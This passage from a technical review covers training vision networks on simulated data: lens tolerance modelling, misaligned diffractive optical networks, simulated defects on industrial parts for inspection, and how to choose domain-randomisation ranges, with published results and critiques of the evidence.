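Retraining the network barely helps because one multiplier can't suit three different lenses. It also raises the nominal unit's error from 0 to 0.009. A lens that passes less contrast but varies less between units works much better. The larger multiplier it needs amplifies sensor noise, but with noise of 1% this adds less than 0.001 to the error.

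The lenses in the experiment changed in the same way. Training with errors increased Lens 2's average spot from 14.2 to 38.7 micrometres, which made the lens itself blurrier but the restored pictures better. Dai and colleagues also used Zemax to make Lens 2 less sensitive to errors by optical measures alone. This produced the smallest spots, at 9.7 micrometres, but the worst restored pictures, at 23.58 decibels.

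Random errors alone weren't enough to find the better design. Dai and colleagues added one penalty for large spots and another for PSFs that change when the lens is perturbed. With random errors but neither penalty, Lens 2 averaged 24.83 decibels, worse than with no tolerance training. With only the penalty for changing PSFs, the optimiser found a lens whose spots were 0.64 mm wide, and its PSFs changed little under perturbation because it blurred everything.

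All of these scores come from simulation. Dai and colleagues also ran a physical test with an existing industrial camera lens. They trained one network with random errors and another without, then slightly disturbed the setup while taking pictures. The network trained with errors gave visibly better pictures of two scenes, but Dai and colleagues report no scores for this test. Since the lens already existed, they could retrain only the network, a step that had added just 0.19 decibels in simulation. The test therefore doesn't show how well a jointly designed lens would work once built. The disturbances may also differ from the errors of a production line.

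### Fitting the simulator to real phones

The tolerances in a design file set how far a manufactured lens may deviate from the design, but the actual deviations can differ. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Optics for Mobile Terminals in Mass Production*, measured manufactured cameras instead. They used several units each of the Huawei Honor 20 Pro phone and a custom-built single-lens reflex camera, and knew the nominal design of both lenses.

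They photographed slanted black-and-white edges and calculated how much contrast each camera kept at each level of detail. They did this in 300 regions of the picture and reduced each region's curve to one number, the area under it. This averages over many pixels, so sensor noise has little effect. They then searched for lens errors that would make simulated edges equally sharp. Let $f$ be the list of differences between measured and simulated areas, and $A$ a table of how much each difference changes when each lens parameter changes. Each round of the search changes the parameters by

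$$\Delta p = -\left(A^{T}A + \epsilon I\right)^{-1} A^{T} f,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ keeps the step small, because the table is accurate only for small changes.

The result is a "proxy camera". Its lens errors may differ from the real ones, since different combinations of errors can blur edges equally, but its pictures should look like those of the measured unit. Chen and colleagues compared simulated and real images using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The proxy cameras were closer to the real phones than the nominal lens was, but didn't match them exactly. Near the edge of the phone's picture, the SSIM was 0.859 for the proxy cameras and 0.806 for the nominal lens. Near the centre, it was 0.927 and 0.896.

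Because a few measured phones can't represent a whole production run, Chen and colleagues took the largest error found for each lens parameter as its tolerance and simulated more cameras with random errors within these limits. They trained a restoration network on images from the virtual cameras. The network's filters change with the input, so it can treat a badly blurred picture differently from a sharp one.

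The results on simulated phone images support this design. On images from a single phone, Chen and colleagues' network scored 34.28 decibels, slightly below the best of the four other networks, which scored 34.56. On images from many phones, it scored 32.28 decibels, compared with 31.86 for that same network. Every network did worse when it had to handle many phones, but theirs lost 2.0 decibels while the others lost 2.7 to 3.7. A network that adjusts to each picture can partly avoid the compromise in the contrast example, where one multiplier had to work for every unit.

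The evidence from real photographs is weaker. They have no perfectly sharp original for comparison, so Chen and colleagues used BRISQUE and NIQE, two measures of how natural a picture looks by itself, where lower scores are better. Among networks trained on many virtual phones, theirs had the best BRISQUE score (43.68, against 45.86 for the runner-up), but another had a slightly better NIQE score (4.056, against 4.131 for theirs). On the reflex camera, their network was best on both. They also show sharper details in photographs from several phones, and a few pictures in which software for finding people and reading text made fewer mistakes than with the phone's own processing.

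This comparison shows which network handles varied lenses best, but not how much training on varied lenses helped, because every network trained on proxy cameras. Measuring that benefit would require training the same network once on the nominal lens and once on the virtual cameras, then testing both versions on real phones.

### How much lens blur hurts recognition

A network that names objects doesn't need to restore every detail, so lens errors might harm it less. In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (2025), Müller, Braun and Keuper measured how lens blur affects networks trained on ordinary photographs. They computed PSFs for 718 published lens designs and chose 100 that covered the range from sharp to poor. They then blurred 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes with the PSFs of those 100 lenses.

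Eight object detectors averaged 47.0 mAP on the original photographs and 38.6 on the blurred ones. The average was 40.9 with blur from the centre of the lens and 35.7 with blur from near its edge. In a related test with stronger blur, the detectors mistook one kind of object for another about twice as often, while errors in the position of the boxes fell slightly.

Training on blurred images raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 33.2% to 41.7% on strongly blurred images, but lowered it from 76.1% to 74.2% on sharp ones. Müller and colleagues trained five other classifiers in this way. The gain was smallest for a plain disc-shaped blur, which was missing from the training images, so training on one kind of blur does not fully prepare a network for another.

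Müller and colleagues took their PSFs from nominal designs, not real lenses, so they measured the effect of differences between lens models, which can be much larger than the differences between units of one model. They argue that nominal designs still represent real lenses well because the two differ only by manufacturing tolerances. They also had to assume a pixel size for each lens, which affects the size of the drop.

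In *Task-Driven Lens Design*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulated production errors in simple lenses of two, three and four elements. They designed these lenses for an image classifier by keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the lens. They then made three randomly perturbed copies of each lens and compared them with perturbed copies of conventional lenses designed for sharp pictures. The classifier had not been trained with lens errors. The errors lowered its accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points with the lenses designed for it and by 1.2 to 3.8 points with the conventional ones.

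These small losses suggest that a classifier can often manage without tolerance modelling. But the three copies of each lens scored within 0.2 points of one another, which is surprisingly close for random errors, and three copies are too few to estimate how bad the worst unit in a thousand would be. The perturbed lenses also existed only in simulation. Yang and colleagues did compare their simulator with a real Canon 50 mm lens, and the measured and simulated PSFs agreed closely, so the nominal design was a good description of that one unit of a well-made commercial lens. Cheap lenses for robots and phones may deviate more from their designs.

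### Working back from the blur to the error

If a simulator can predict the blur from the errors, a network can learn to estimate the errors from the blur. A factory could then correct a misaligned lens, or a developer could simulate each unit separately. In *Deep Learning for Optical Misalignment Diagnostics in Multi-Lens Imaging Systems*, Slor, Oren and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on 500,000 simulated copies of a six-lens photographic objective. Two pairs of its lenses are cemented together, so four parts can move. The network received the exact positions at which 400 rays hit a screen, for two colours and two screen distances, and output three shifts and two tilts for each part.

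With shifts of up to 1 mm and tilts of up to 1° in each direction, the network's average errors were about 0.03 mm and 0.011°. Guessing zero every time would give average errors of about 0.5 mm and 0.5°, so the network recovers most of the information. It would be much less useful for a lens already within tolerance. If shifts have Dai and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.013 mm, guessing zero gives an average error of 0.011 mm, about a third of the network's. A factory could use this network to find large assembly errors, but fine adjustment would probably need one trained on much smaller errors.

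A real camera records only the total light at each pixel, not where each ray lands. Slor and colleagues therefore trained a second network on simulated pictures of a test chart. For the six-lens objective, its average errors were 0.089 mm for shifts of up to 0.25 mm and 0.505° for tilts of up to 3°. Always guessing zero would give average errors of 0.125 mm and 1.5°, so the network learned fairly little about the shifts and rather more about the tilts. It did much better on a simple two-lens system.

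Slor and colleagues write that the method is ready for real systems because their simulation includes effects such as scattering and reflections. But they tested it only in simulation, so both networks could have their own sim-to-real gap.

### Networks made of printed layers

A diffractive network is itself manufactured, as a stack of thin plates covered with tiny printed features that delay the light passing through them. Training on a computer sets the thickness of every feature so that, for example, light from a handwritten 3 ends up mostly on the detector for 3. These thicknesses act as the network's weights, and they are fixed once the plates are printed. A misplaced plate sends light to the wrong features of the next plate.

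Mengu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Misalignment Resilient Diffractive Optical Networks*, simulated a five-plate network for handwritten digits. They used a method they call "vaccination", moving every plate sideways by a random distance for each batch of training images, with all distances up to a limit equally likely. They give the limits in wavelengths of the light, and four adjacent features are about 2.1 wavelengths wide.

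The network trained without shifts recognised 97.77% of test digits when perfectly aligned, but only 38.40% with random shifts of up to 2.12 wavelengths. A network trained with shifts of this size recognised 96.1% when perfectly aligned and 94.44% when shifted. Shifts along the direction of the light did less harm. The network trained without shifts still recognised 49.8% of digits when these shifts reached 19.2 wavelengths.

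Training can't make up for every error. With shifts of 8.48 wavelengths, about a twelfth of the width of a plate, the network trained without shifts was 12.8% accurate, close to guessing, and the one trained with them reached 67.53%. Adding a small electronic layer after the detectors, with 110 adjustable numbers, raised this to 79.6%. Training with a wide range of shifts also lowers accuracy more than training with a narrow range when the alignment is good. A network trained for small shifts kept 97.38% accuracy in perfect alignment.

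In these tests, every digit passed through a newly misaligned stack, so the accuracies are averages over 10,000 different stacks. They don't show whether a few of those stacks would have failed on nearly every digit.

Mengu and colleagues also 3D-printed two networks and tested them with terahertz radiation, whose wavelength of about 0.75 mm allows features large enough to print. Because the detector was noisy and the plates absorbed most of the radiation, the team trained new designs that let more of it through. In simulation with perfect alignment, the design trained without shifts recognised 97.19% of digits and the one trained with shifts 89.5%. The team then printed six digits that both designs had classified correctly in simulation and tested each network on them with the third plate in 12 wrong positions, making 72 measurements per network. The network trained without shifts misclassified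 23 of the 72, and the network trained with shifts misclassified two.

This is the strongest hardware evidence so far that training with random assembly errors works, because both networks were physically built and the difference between them was large. The test included some positions along the direction of the light that were outside the training range, which made it harder. In other respects, it was easier than the simulation. Only one plate moved, whereas all five had moved during training, and the test used only digits that both designs could classify, which hid the eight-point loss in accuracy. The experiment also did not measure how often ordinary assembly would cause errors this large.

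Adding plates makes a diffractive network more capable but also more sensitive to misalignment. Mengu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Diffractive Interconnects*, trained a five-plate network to rearrange an image's pixels and included plate rotation among the simulated errors. In a design trained without simulated errors, a combination of sideways shifts of up to a twelfth of a wavelength, shifts of up to 3 wavelengths along the light's path and rotations of up to 0.5° raised the output error about two-thousandfold. The digit classifier tolerated larger sideways shifts because its answer depends only on which detector is brightest.

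### Errors that depend on one another

Dai, Slor, Mengu and their colleagues all draw each part's error independently, but errors in a factory often share a cause. A worn mould can give thousands of plastic lenses the same wrong curvature, and a crooked holder can push several elements to the same side.

Suppose that two elements are off-centre by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and that the resulting coma is $s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how sensitive the lens is to each error. If both errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the coma is

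$$\sigma^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho\, s_1 s_2).$$

Two independent errors give a standard deviation of $1.41\,s\sigma$, whether their sensitivities are equal ($s$ and $s$) or opposite ($s$ and $-s$). If the two errors are always equal, the standard deviation is $2\,s\sigma$ with equal sensitivities and zero with opposite ones. Drawing the errors independently can therefore overstate or understate the blur, depending on the lens.

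Adjustments during assembly create a similar dependence. If a factory focuses each finished camera by moving its sensor, the sensor's position corrects much of the defocus caused by thickness and curvature errors. A simulator that samples these errors but leaves the sensor in its nominal position would train the network on blur that the shipped cameras don't have.

Chen and colleagues found that when the commercial lens design program CODE V inferred errors from the measured sharpness, those errors produced more blur than the real phones had. They attribute this to the program calculating the effect of each error separately instead of for the lens as a whole. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because CODE V outputs a range for each error and they used the middle of that range.

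The proxy cameras initially preserve which errors occur together, since each one is a complete set of errors that reproduces a real phone. But drawing extra virtual cameras from the largest error found for each parameter seems to lose this information. Drawing small variations around each measured phone would keep it, but the virtual cameras would stay closer to the few phones measured.

When measurements are scarce, a developer can model each error as $d_i = b + e_i$, where the simulator draws $b$ once for each virtual batch of lenses and $e_i$ separately for each element. This requires an estimate of how much of the variation the elements share, which a factory could get by measuring a few units from several batches. None of these papers compared the same network trained with independent errors and with correlated errors, so it is unknown how much the difference matters.

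### Learning the fabrication process from measurements

Some manufacturing errors are mostly systematic. For example, a process may round off sharp corners on every unit. Training with random variations centred on the design makes the system less sensitive to such errors but doesn't correct them. If the simulator can predict the rounding, the design can be changed to compensate.

Zheng, Zhao and So (2023), in *Neural Lithography*, did this for tiny optical elements printed with laser light in a light-sensitive resin. The height of the surface at each point determines how much it delays the light. A designer usually assumes that the printer reproduces the requested heights $M$ exactly. In reality, it produces $g(M)$, because the laser spot has a finite width, reactive molecules spread through the resin, and the structure shrinks as it dries. Zheng and colleagues learned an approximation $\hat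 g$ and then searched for the request

$$M^{*} = \arg\min_M \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat g(M))\big),$$

where $f$ computes what the element does to light and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the goal.

To learn $\hat g$, they printed 96 random patterns with 12 height levels spaced 0.1 micrometres apart, and measured the results with an atomic force microscope. Their model follows the physical steps of blurring, hardening, spreading and shrinking, and uses small neural networks to model the effects that the formulas leave out. It predicted measured patterns better than formulas alone, which were too rigid, or a general-purpose neural network, which overfitted.

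The researchers used the learned model of the printer to design elements that project a small image when a laser shines through them, then printed and tested the elements. As with networks trained on clean renders, the designs that scored best in simulation, measured by SSIM, scored worst when built. These designs were made without the printer model and contained fine detail that the printer couldn't reproduce. Designs made with the model had a lower SSIM in simulation but the highest when built.

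Zheng and colleagues also printed flat lenses, and those designed with the learned model gave pictures with more contrast. For some of the lenses, software then sharpened the picture using the PSF measured on the finished lens. The lens designed with the model still kept more detail. Software can use the measured PSF to correct for blur, but it can't recover detail that the lens didn't transmit.

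The error that remains after this correction is partly random. A printed surface meant to be flat had a roughness of 16 nanometres, compared with 1.25 for the bare material underneath. The model's average prediction error was 24 nanometres, about a quarter of one height step. More measurements could reduce that error, but not the part caused by roughness that differs from one print to the next. A developer could simulate that part by adding random variation to the learned model's predictions. The model may also be wrong for designs unlike the 96 patterns, and a search for the best design may well find those where it is wrong. Another printing process would need new measurements, and often a different model.

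## Simulating defects and variation in manufactured parts

Manufactured parts differ from their design files, just as camera lenses do. The file for a steel bracket contains its nominal dimensions, usually with perfectly flat faces and sharp edges, and a renderer often gives the part a uniform finish. A real bracket has slightly rounded edges, milling marks, fingerprints and perhaps a scratch from the bin it arrived in. A worker may also have bolted it on half a degree crooked.

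### Why a shallow scratch can show more than a wrong dimension

In an ideal camera, an error $e$ in a part's dimensions shifts its edge in the image by $fe/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $Z$ is the distance to the part. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the part half a metre away, an error of 0.1 mm shifts the edge by 0.4 pixels, which hardly matters to most detectors. With the same camera and distance, bending a sheet-metal part 2 mm out of shape shifts its edge by 8 pixels.

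A scratch is visible because it changes the angle of the surface. When polished metal tilts by some angle, the light it reflects turns by twice that angle. A V-shaped scratch 0.1 mm wide and 0.01 mm deep has walls that slope by about 11°, so they reflect light about 23° away from the direction the surrounding metal does. The scratch is 0.4 pixels wide, but it can appear as a bright line on a dark surface or a dark line on a bright one.

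*Stochastic Geometry Models for Texture Synthesis of Machined Metallic Surfaces* (2024), which models sandblasted and milled metal, explains that machining determines the fine shape of the surface, which strongly affects how it reflects light. In *Synthetic Data for Defect Segmentation on Complex Metal Surfaces*, Fulir (2023) shows one scratch on a curved part changing shape and contrast with the viewing angle, with the surface texture hiding part of it in some views. Pasting a photographed scratch onto a render would not reproduce these changes.

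### When a scratch is a defect

A robot that picks brackets out of a bin should ignore scratches, while an inspection system may have to find them. Their networks could train on the same rendered image with different labels. The robot's label contains only the bracket's position, which makes the scratch nuisance variation, and the inspection system's label adds a mask of the scratch.

Inspection usually involves harmless marks as well as defects. If a factory rejects parts with scratches longer than 2 mm, the training images need to include shorter scratches labelled as acceptable, because a network whose examples of good parts are all spotless may learn that any mark is a defect. Lebert (2022) describes a similar problem with products already in use, where an assistant for inspectors has to distinguish defects from normal wear.

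### Ways to add imperfections

Engineers who study tolerances already have methods for simulating imperfect shapes. *Object shape error modelling and simulation during early design stage* (2020) divides them into two groups. One group changes the nominal shape directly, by moving the points that define it. The other builds the error from standard deformation patterns, such as a bend or a twist, found in measurements or simulations. A point $x$ on the surface then moves to

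$$x' = x + n(x)\sum_k a_k\,\phi_k(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is the direction straight out of the surface, $\phi_k$ are the patterns and $a_k$ are random strengths, different for each simulated part.

Simulating a bent part requires moving neighbouring points together, because shifting each one independently would make the part rough instead. *Deep Generative Models for Geometric Design Under Uncertainty* (2021) does this for aircraft wing profiles by randomly moving 24 control points and deforming the outline smoothly between them. It uses the shapes to design wings, not to train image networks, and they are not meant to match the errors of a real factory.

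Simulating a surface imperfection seldom requires changing the part's shape. Renderers can wrap images called texture maps around a part. A colour map stores the colour at each point, a roughness map stores how much the surface scatters light, and a normal map stores the direction the surface faces. Changing the normal map can make a flat surface reflect light as if it had a groove. *Procedural Bump-based Defect Synthesis for Industrial Inspection* (2025) calculates these directions during rendering instead of storing them in a map, and also outputs an exact mask of each scratch or dent.

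A procedural scratch, meaning one that a program draws by rule, needs a path and a cross-section. *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset of screen-printing defects, draws the path as a random walk with momentum, in which each step tends to continue in the previous direction. For scratches on jet engine blades, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically synthesized data for deep learning-based visual scratch inspection of aerospace alloys*, have a person draw the paths and a program add the cross-section, a groove with a ridge on each side. The groove gets deeper with more force and shallower with harder metal. If its cross-section has area $A$ and the sides of each ridge rise at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the ridge height is

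$$h = \sqrt{\frac{A}{\cot\alpha + \cot\beta}}.$$

Each ridge is a triangle with area $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2(\cot\alpha + \cot\beta)$, so the two ridges together have area $A$. The formula therefore assumes that the scratch pushes metal aside without removing any.

Other defects need their own models. In *Expanding Domain Coverage in Injection Molding Quality Inspection with Physically-Based Synthetic Data*, Schraml and Notni (2025) render a plastic cup with colour streaks or with a short shot, where the plastic hasn't filled the mould. They vary the size and severity of both defects.

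For assemblies, the simulator shifts or rotates one part relative to another. If a pin should sit within 1 mm of its nominal depth, a program could sample offsets between −5 and 5 mm and label those within 1 mm as correct. If all offsets were equally likely, only a fifth of the examples would be correct. A developer might therefore sample more offsets near the limit, where correct and incorrect assemblies are hardest to tell apart.

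### CAD2Render

Moonen, Vanherle and colleagues (2023), in *CAD2Render*, describe an open-source generator, built on the Unity game engine, that combines several of these methods. It makes a training image as follows:

1. Choose random parts from a folder of 3D models and place them in the scene.
2. Give each part a material, defined by maps for colour, roughness, surface direction and small height differences. The maps can come from a real sample, an online library or a program.
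3. Vary the material. One tool makes new versions of a texture by copying random patches from an example and then rearranging pixels until the seams disappear.
4. Add scratches, rust or polishing lines. For rust and scratches, a smoothly varying random pattern determines where the damage appears.
5. Draw the camera position and lighting, then render and label the image, much as SynthRender does.

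Rendering 10,000 images at 1280 by 720 pixels on a consumer graphics card took about 8 hours with path tracing and 2.3 hours with rasterisation, the method most games use.

Moonen and colleagues trained two networks on 20,000 such images of a stamped metal plate about 7 cm wide, one to find the plate and one to estimate its pose. On real photographs, the position errors had standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.4 mm along the table and 11 mm in height. This is precise enough for many picking tasks, although the largest error along the table was almost 1 cm.

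They also tested an assembly of two aluminium beams joined by rubber insulators. A network trained on renders located the points where the parts should meet, and a simple rule rejected the assembly if two matching points were too far apart. This method judged all 26 real images correctly, but with so few images, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%.

Neither test shows whether the scratches and rust helped. Moonen and colleagues leave it to other work to examine how CAD2Render's variations affect accuracy, and they do not describe varying the parts' dimensions.

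### Seventeen industrial objects

Small differences between parts matter most when two parts look alike. Zhu, Bilal and colleagues tested this in *Towards Sim-to-Real Industrial Parts Classification with Synthetic Dataset* (2024), using SIP-17, a dataset of 17 objects from six sorting and inspection tasks, mostly involving truck parts. They made two sets of 33,000 renders. Both varied the camera angle and the direction and strength of the light. The randomised set also had coloured light, random photographs as backgrounds, colour tints, blur and noise.

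They trained five kinds of classifier on each set and tested them on 566 real photographs. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, the best network overall.

| Task | Plain renders | Randomised renders | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts from a truck cabin | 82.4% | 83.3% | 20% |
| Three forks | 91.3% | 93.5% | 33% |
| Two gears, a pinion and a coupling half | 66.4% | 77.9% | 25% |
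| A cross and two pins | 81.7% | 90.4% | 33% |
| Front or back of a wheel, with or without a screw | 48.4% | 53.1% | 25% |

Randomisation helped the older network ResNet much more. On the gears, its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 71.8%.

Average accuracy hides failures on some parts. ConvNeXt recognised only 55.9% of the images of one gear, which it confused with the other gear and the coupling half, parts that share about half of its shape. It also confused a small black hook with a black plug, and randomisation lowered its accuracy on the hook from 65.0% to 37.5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network relied on the image's overall brightness, because the real hooks were photographed on a black surface.

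The wheel result is worse than it looks, because a network that always recognised the side of the wheel but guessed whether the screw was there would score 50%. Most of ConvNeXt's mistakes were about the screw. In the sixth task, checking rubber O-rings on an engine part, ConvNeXt recognised 95.2% of correct assemblies but only 21.4% of those with a ring out of place and 2.4% of those with a ring missing. It labelled most of the faulty assemblies as correct, an especially harmful mistake in inspection.

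In their beam test, Moonen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the network only to locate the parts and a distance rule to judge the assembly. The task was also easier because the parts were larger and viewed from straight above.

SIP-17 gives no evidence about surface imperfections, because each part had a single colour close to the real one and all parts had the same roughness and shininess.

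### Breaks in car doors

Cordier, Gutierrez and Plessis (2022), in *Improving generalization with synthetic training data for deep learning based quality inspection*, simulated defects directly. They wanted to detect breaks a few centimetres long in car doors about 2 m long. They modelled the factory's conveyor belt and nine cameras in Blender and placed breaks of random size at random positions on the doors. Each break combined a deformed surface, a change of material and a hole. They also varied the lamps, the cameras and the doors' material.

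They trained on 8,871 simulated images or 10,000 real ones, each showing at least one break. Some training sets also included 10,000 real images of healthy doors. The main test used real images from the same production line. Four more tests changed the cameras and lights, the door (right instead of left, or rear instead of front) or the appearance of the breaks. The table gives mAP for five of the training sets. These scores aren't comparable with mAP50 because any overlap between a predicted and a true box counted as a match.

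| Test | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated, plus healthy real | Real and simulated | Real, plus healthy simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.913 | 0.316 | 0.563 | 0.913 | 0.923 |
| New cameras and lights | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.664 | 0.663 |
| Right door | 0.421 | 0.402 | 0.489 | 0.622 | 0.551 |
| Rear door | 0.432 | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.560 | 0.479 |
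| New kind of break | 0.591 | 0.099 | 0.367 | 0.619 | 0.564 |

The network trained only on simulated images did far worse than the baseline trained on real images on the main test, but about as well on the two other doors. Adding real images of doors without defects improved every score except the rear door's. These images are easy to collect because most doors have no defects, and they show the network what an ordinary surface looks like in the factory.

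Cordier and colleagues suggest that the score on the new kind of break was only 0.099 because these breaks differed in size from the simulated ones. Their first simulated breaks had been too big, and correcting this had a significant effect, though they give no scores. But size can't be the whole explanation, because adding healthy images, which contain no breaks, raised the score to 0.367.

False alarms accounted for much of the trouble that the baseline network, trained on real images, had with new conditions. It still found most breaks, but it often mistook the stamped holes in a door for cracks, and the new cameras and doors made more of these holes visible. Adding simulated images to the real ones reduced the false alarms.

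Comparing the last two columns nearly isolates the effect of the simulated defects. In the transfer test with new cameras and lights, intact simulated doors helped as much as broken ones, so the benefit came from more varied views and surfaces. In the other three transfer tests, including the breaks added between 0.055 and 0.081. The breaks didn't help on the main test, where 10,000 real images already showed what breaks looked like.

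More recent defect generators haven't removed the need for real images. ScratchSim, described by Sinha and colleagues, renders procedural scratches on a matte industrial grip and a glossy toy car. Detectors trained only on its images performed clearly worse than those trained on real ones. *SynSur* (Kühn, 2026) used a diffusion model to draw defects into photographs of intact parts, and also found that the resulting images could not replace real data. Images made this way have no exact labels, and Sinha and colleagues report that the software for outlining the defects worked for small pits but failed on thin, faint scratches.

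Developers also lack a reliable way to judge simulated defects before training a network on them. Cordier and colleagues write that they couldn't predict how well a change to the defects would work without this training. Fulir, Jeziorski and Bosnar found a trend suggesting that measures of similarity between real and simulated metal surfaces could predict detection performance, which would avoid much of this trial and error.

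### Testing one kind of imperfection at a time

Surface material is the best-tested type of simulated variation. In *Domain Randomization for Object Detection in Manufacturing Applications using Synthetic Data*, Zhu, Henningsson and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images of parts with either random textures or only realistic metals and plastics. They tested the detectors on real photographs and averaged the results of three training runs per setting.

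| Parts | Random textures, mAP50 | Realistic materials, mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten metal parts for a robot | 91.9 | 96.4 |
| Truck cabin parts | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| Forks | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Metal transmission parts | 94.6 | 95.3 |

Realistic materials clearly helped only on the first set of metal parts. In SynthRender, random materials had worked better than hand-made ones. The results may be compatible, since the realistic materials here came from a library and could still vary from image to image. With realistic metal, the detector still confused the two look-alike gears from SIP-17.

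Wang and colleagues kept the scratches the same and rendered the blades with three combinations of colour, roughness and metallic shine. Compared with real photographs, the renders had PSNRs of 34.7, 27.6 and 23.4 decibels. The closest match gave the best results when there were few renders, but the differences in results shrank as the number of renders grew. All three training sets also included 20 real photographs, which may have supplied the texture that the poorer renders lacked.

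With the best finish, adding 1,200 renders to those 20 photographs raised the IoU for scratches from 0.66 to 0.83. The renders varied the lighting and camera as well as the scratches, so the gain can't be credited to the scratch model alone. The network still missed places where a scratch changed from bright to dark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the nearly constant depth of their simulated scratches.

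*Towards Automated Assembly Quality Inspection with Synthetic Data and Domain Randomization* (Zhu, Henningsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator that keeps the parts of an assembly in their correct spatial relationships and gives each part its own texture. Compared with a generator for separate objects, it raised mAP50 on real images by more than 15% in two assembly tasks. The comparison tests both changes together and doesn't measure the effect of small random offsets.

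No study appears to have trained image networks with and without dimensional variation in the pictured parts and compared them on real parts. The pixel calculation suggests that the benefit of adding variation would usually be slight for small, rigid parts, but it could be larger for bent sheet metal, flexible plastic or a network that has to measure a gap. Training on varied shapes may also not be enough for systems that use the design file after training. Tao and Choi note that some pose estimators compare each photograph with renders of the 3D model, and a bent part would still not match the nominal shape.

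## Choosing the ranges and adding real data

Anyone who simulates bent brackets, noisy sensors or coloured lamps has to choose a range for the amount of bend, noise or colour. If the range is too narrow, the real value may lie outside it. If it is too wide, the network trains on cases that will never occur and may learn a conservative compromise that suits none of them.

A small calculation shows both errors. Suppose a network has to judge the shade of a part's paint, $a$, from its brightness in the image, $x = a + b$, where $b$ is the effect of the lamp. The shade has mean 0 and variance 1, and the simulator draws $b$ with mean 0 and variance $v$, both from normal distributions. The best estimate of the shade is then $x/(1+v)$. If the lamp in the real factory always has $b = 1$, the mean squared errors are

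$$E_{\text{sim}} = \frac{v}{1+v}, \qquad E_{\text{real}} = \frac{v^2 + 1}{(1+v)^2}.$$

| Variance of the simulated lamp | Error on simulated data | Error on real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A variance four times too small does exactly as much harm as one four times too large. The simulated error keeps rising as the variance increases, so it doesn't show which value is best, and a developer who minimised it would choose the worst setting. Unlike in the example with two cues, the network has no other cue to use.

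Wide ranges can also make a task impossible. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, simulated a robot arm that has to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they varied the sizes and the rope widely, many of the simulated pegs were too big for the hole or hung on too short a rope, so the robot could learn nothing from them.

### Four ways to set a range

| Method | What determines the ranges | Real data needed |
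|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tests of the hardware | Measurements of each setting |
| Automatic domain randomisation | The learner's success in simulation | None, apart from any calibration of the starting point |
| SimOpt | The match between simulated and real recordings | A few real runs per round, without scores |
| BayRn | Results on the real task | Scores from real trials |

Most of the evidence on the last three methods comes from robot control, where the network is a policy, meaning that it chooses the robot's next action from sensor readings.

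Measurement is the obvious starting point for choosing the ranges. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, point out that repeated tests give an average and an uncertainty for each physical setting, which together define a normal distribution to draw from. They advise varying only the few settings known to matter at first, because the number of simulations needed to cover all combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. Noise in the simulated sensors should match the precision of the real ones, because much weaker noise has no effect and much stronger noise prevents the robot from learning.

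But a measurement describes only one machine on one day. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, temperature and battery charge among the things that change a robot's behaviour over time. A range therefore has to cover this drift and the differences between units, as well as measurement uncertainty. Even exact measurements don't determine how much variation to add, as the inconclusive search for the best multiple of a depth camera's noise showed.

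Sometimes researchers have to improve the simulator before they choose the ranges. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough. Jie Tan and colleagues first had to improve the model of the robot's motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

### Widening the ranges as the learner succeeds

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI, introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR). Each setting $i$ has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, which start at the same value. For the policy that moved the hand, this was a value calibrated on the real robot; for the vision network, it was zero randomisation. While the network trains on scenes from the current ranges, a second process adjusts them:

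1. Pick a setting at random, and one of its two limits.
2. Fix the setting at that limit and draw all the others from their ranges.
3. Test the network there and store the result.
4. Once there are enough results for that limit, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it back.

The researchers measured the overall width as the average of $\log(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L)$ over all settings, so an increase of 0.69 means the ranges have doubled on average.

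The vision network estimated the position and rotation of a Rubik's cube from three camera images. The table compares it with a network trained without randomisation and one trained on hand-tuned ranges.

| Training ranges | Rotation error, simulated | Rotation error, real | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 3.95° | 128.83° | 69.4 mm |
| Tuned by hand, 76 hours | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.5 mm |
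| ADR, after 21 hours | 5.02° | 8.93° | 7.6 mm |
| ADR, after 31 hours | 15.68° | 8.44° | 7.3 mm |
| ADR, after 75 hours | 15.76° | 7.48° | 6.2 mm |

Between the first and last ADR rows, the ranges became about four times as wide, the simulated error tripled, and the real error fell. By the end, the real error was less than half the simulated error. The sim-to-real gap was therefore negative, meaning the network was now more accurate on photographs than on renders.

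The network also trained for longer, so the wider ranges may not explain all of the drop in error on real images. ADR was only slightly better than the hand-tuned ranges at about the same training time, which is the fairest comparison. Its main benefit for vision seems to be that nobody has to tune the ranges by hand.

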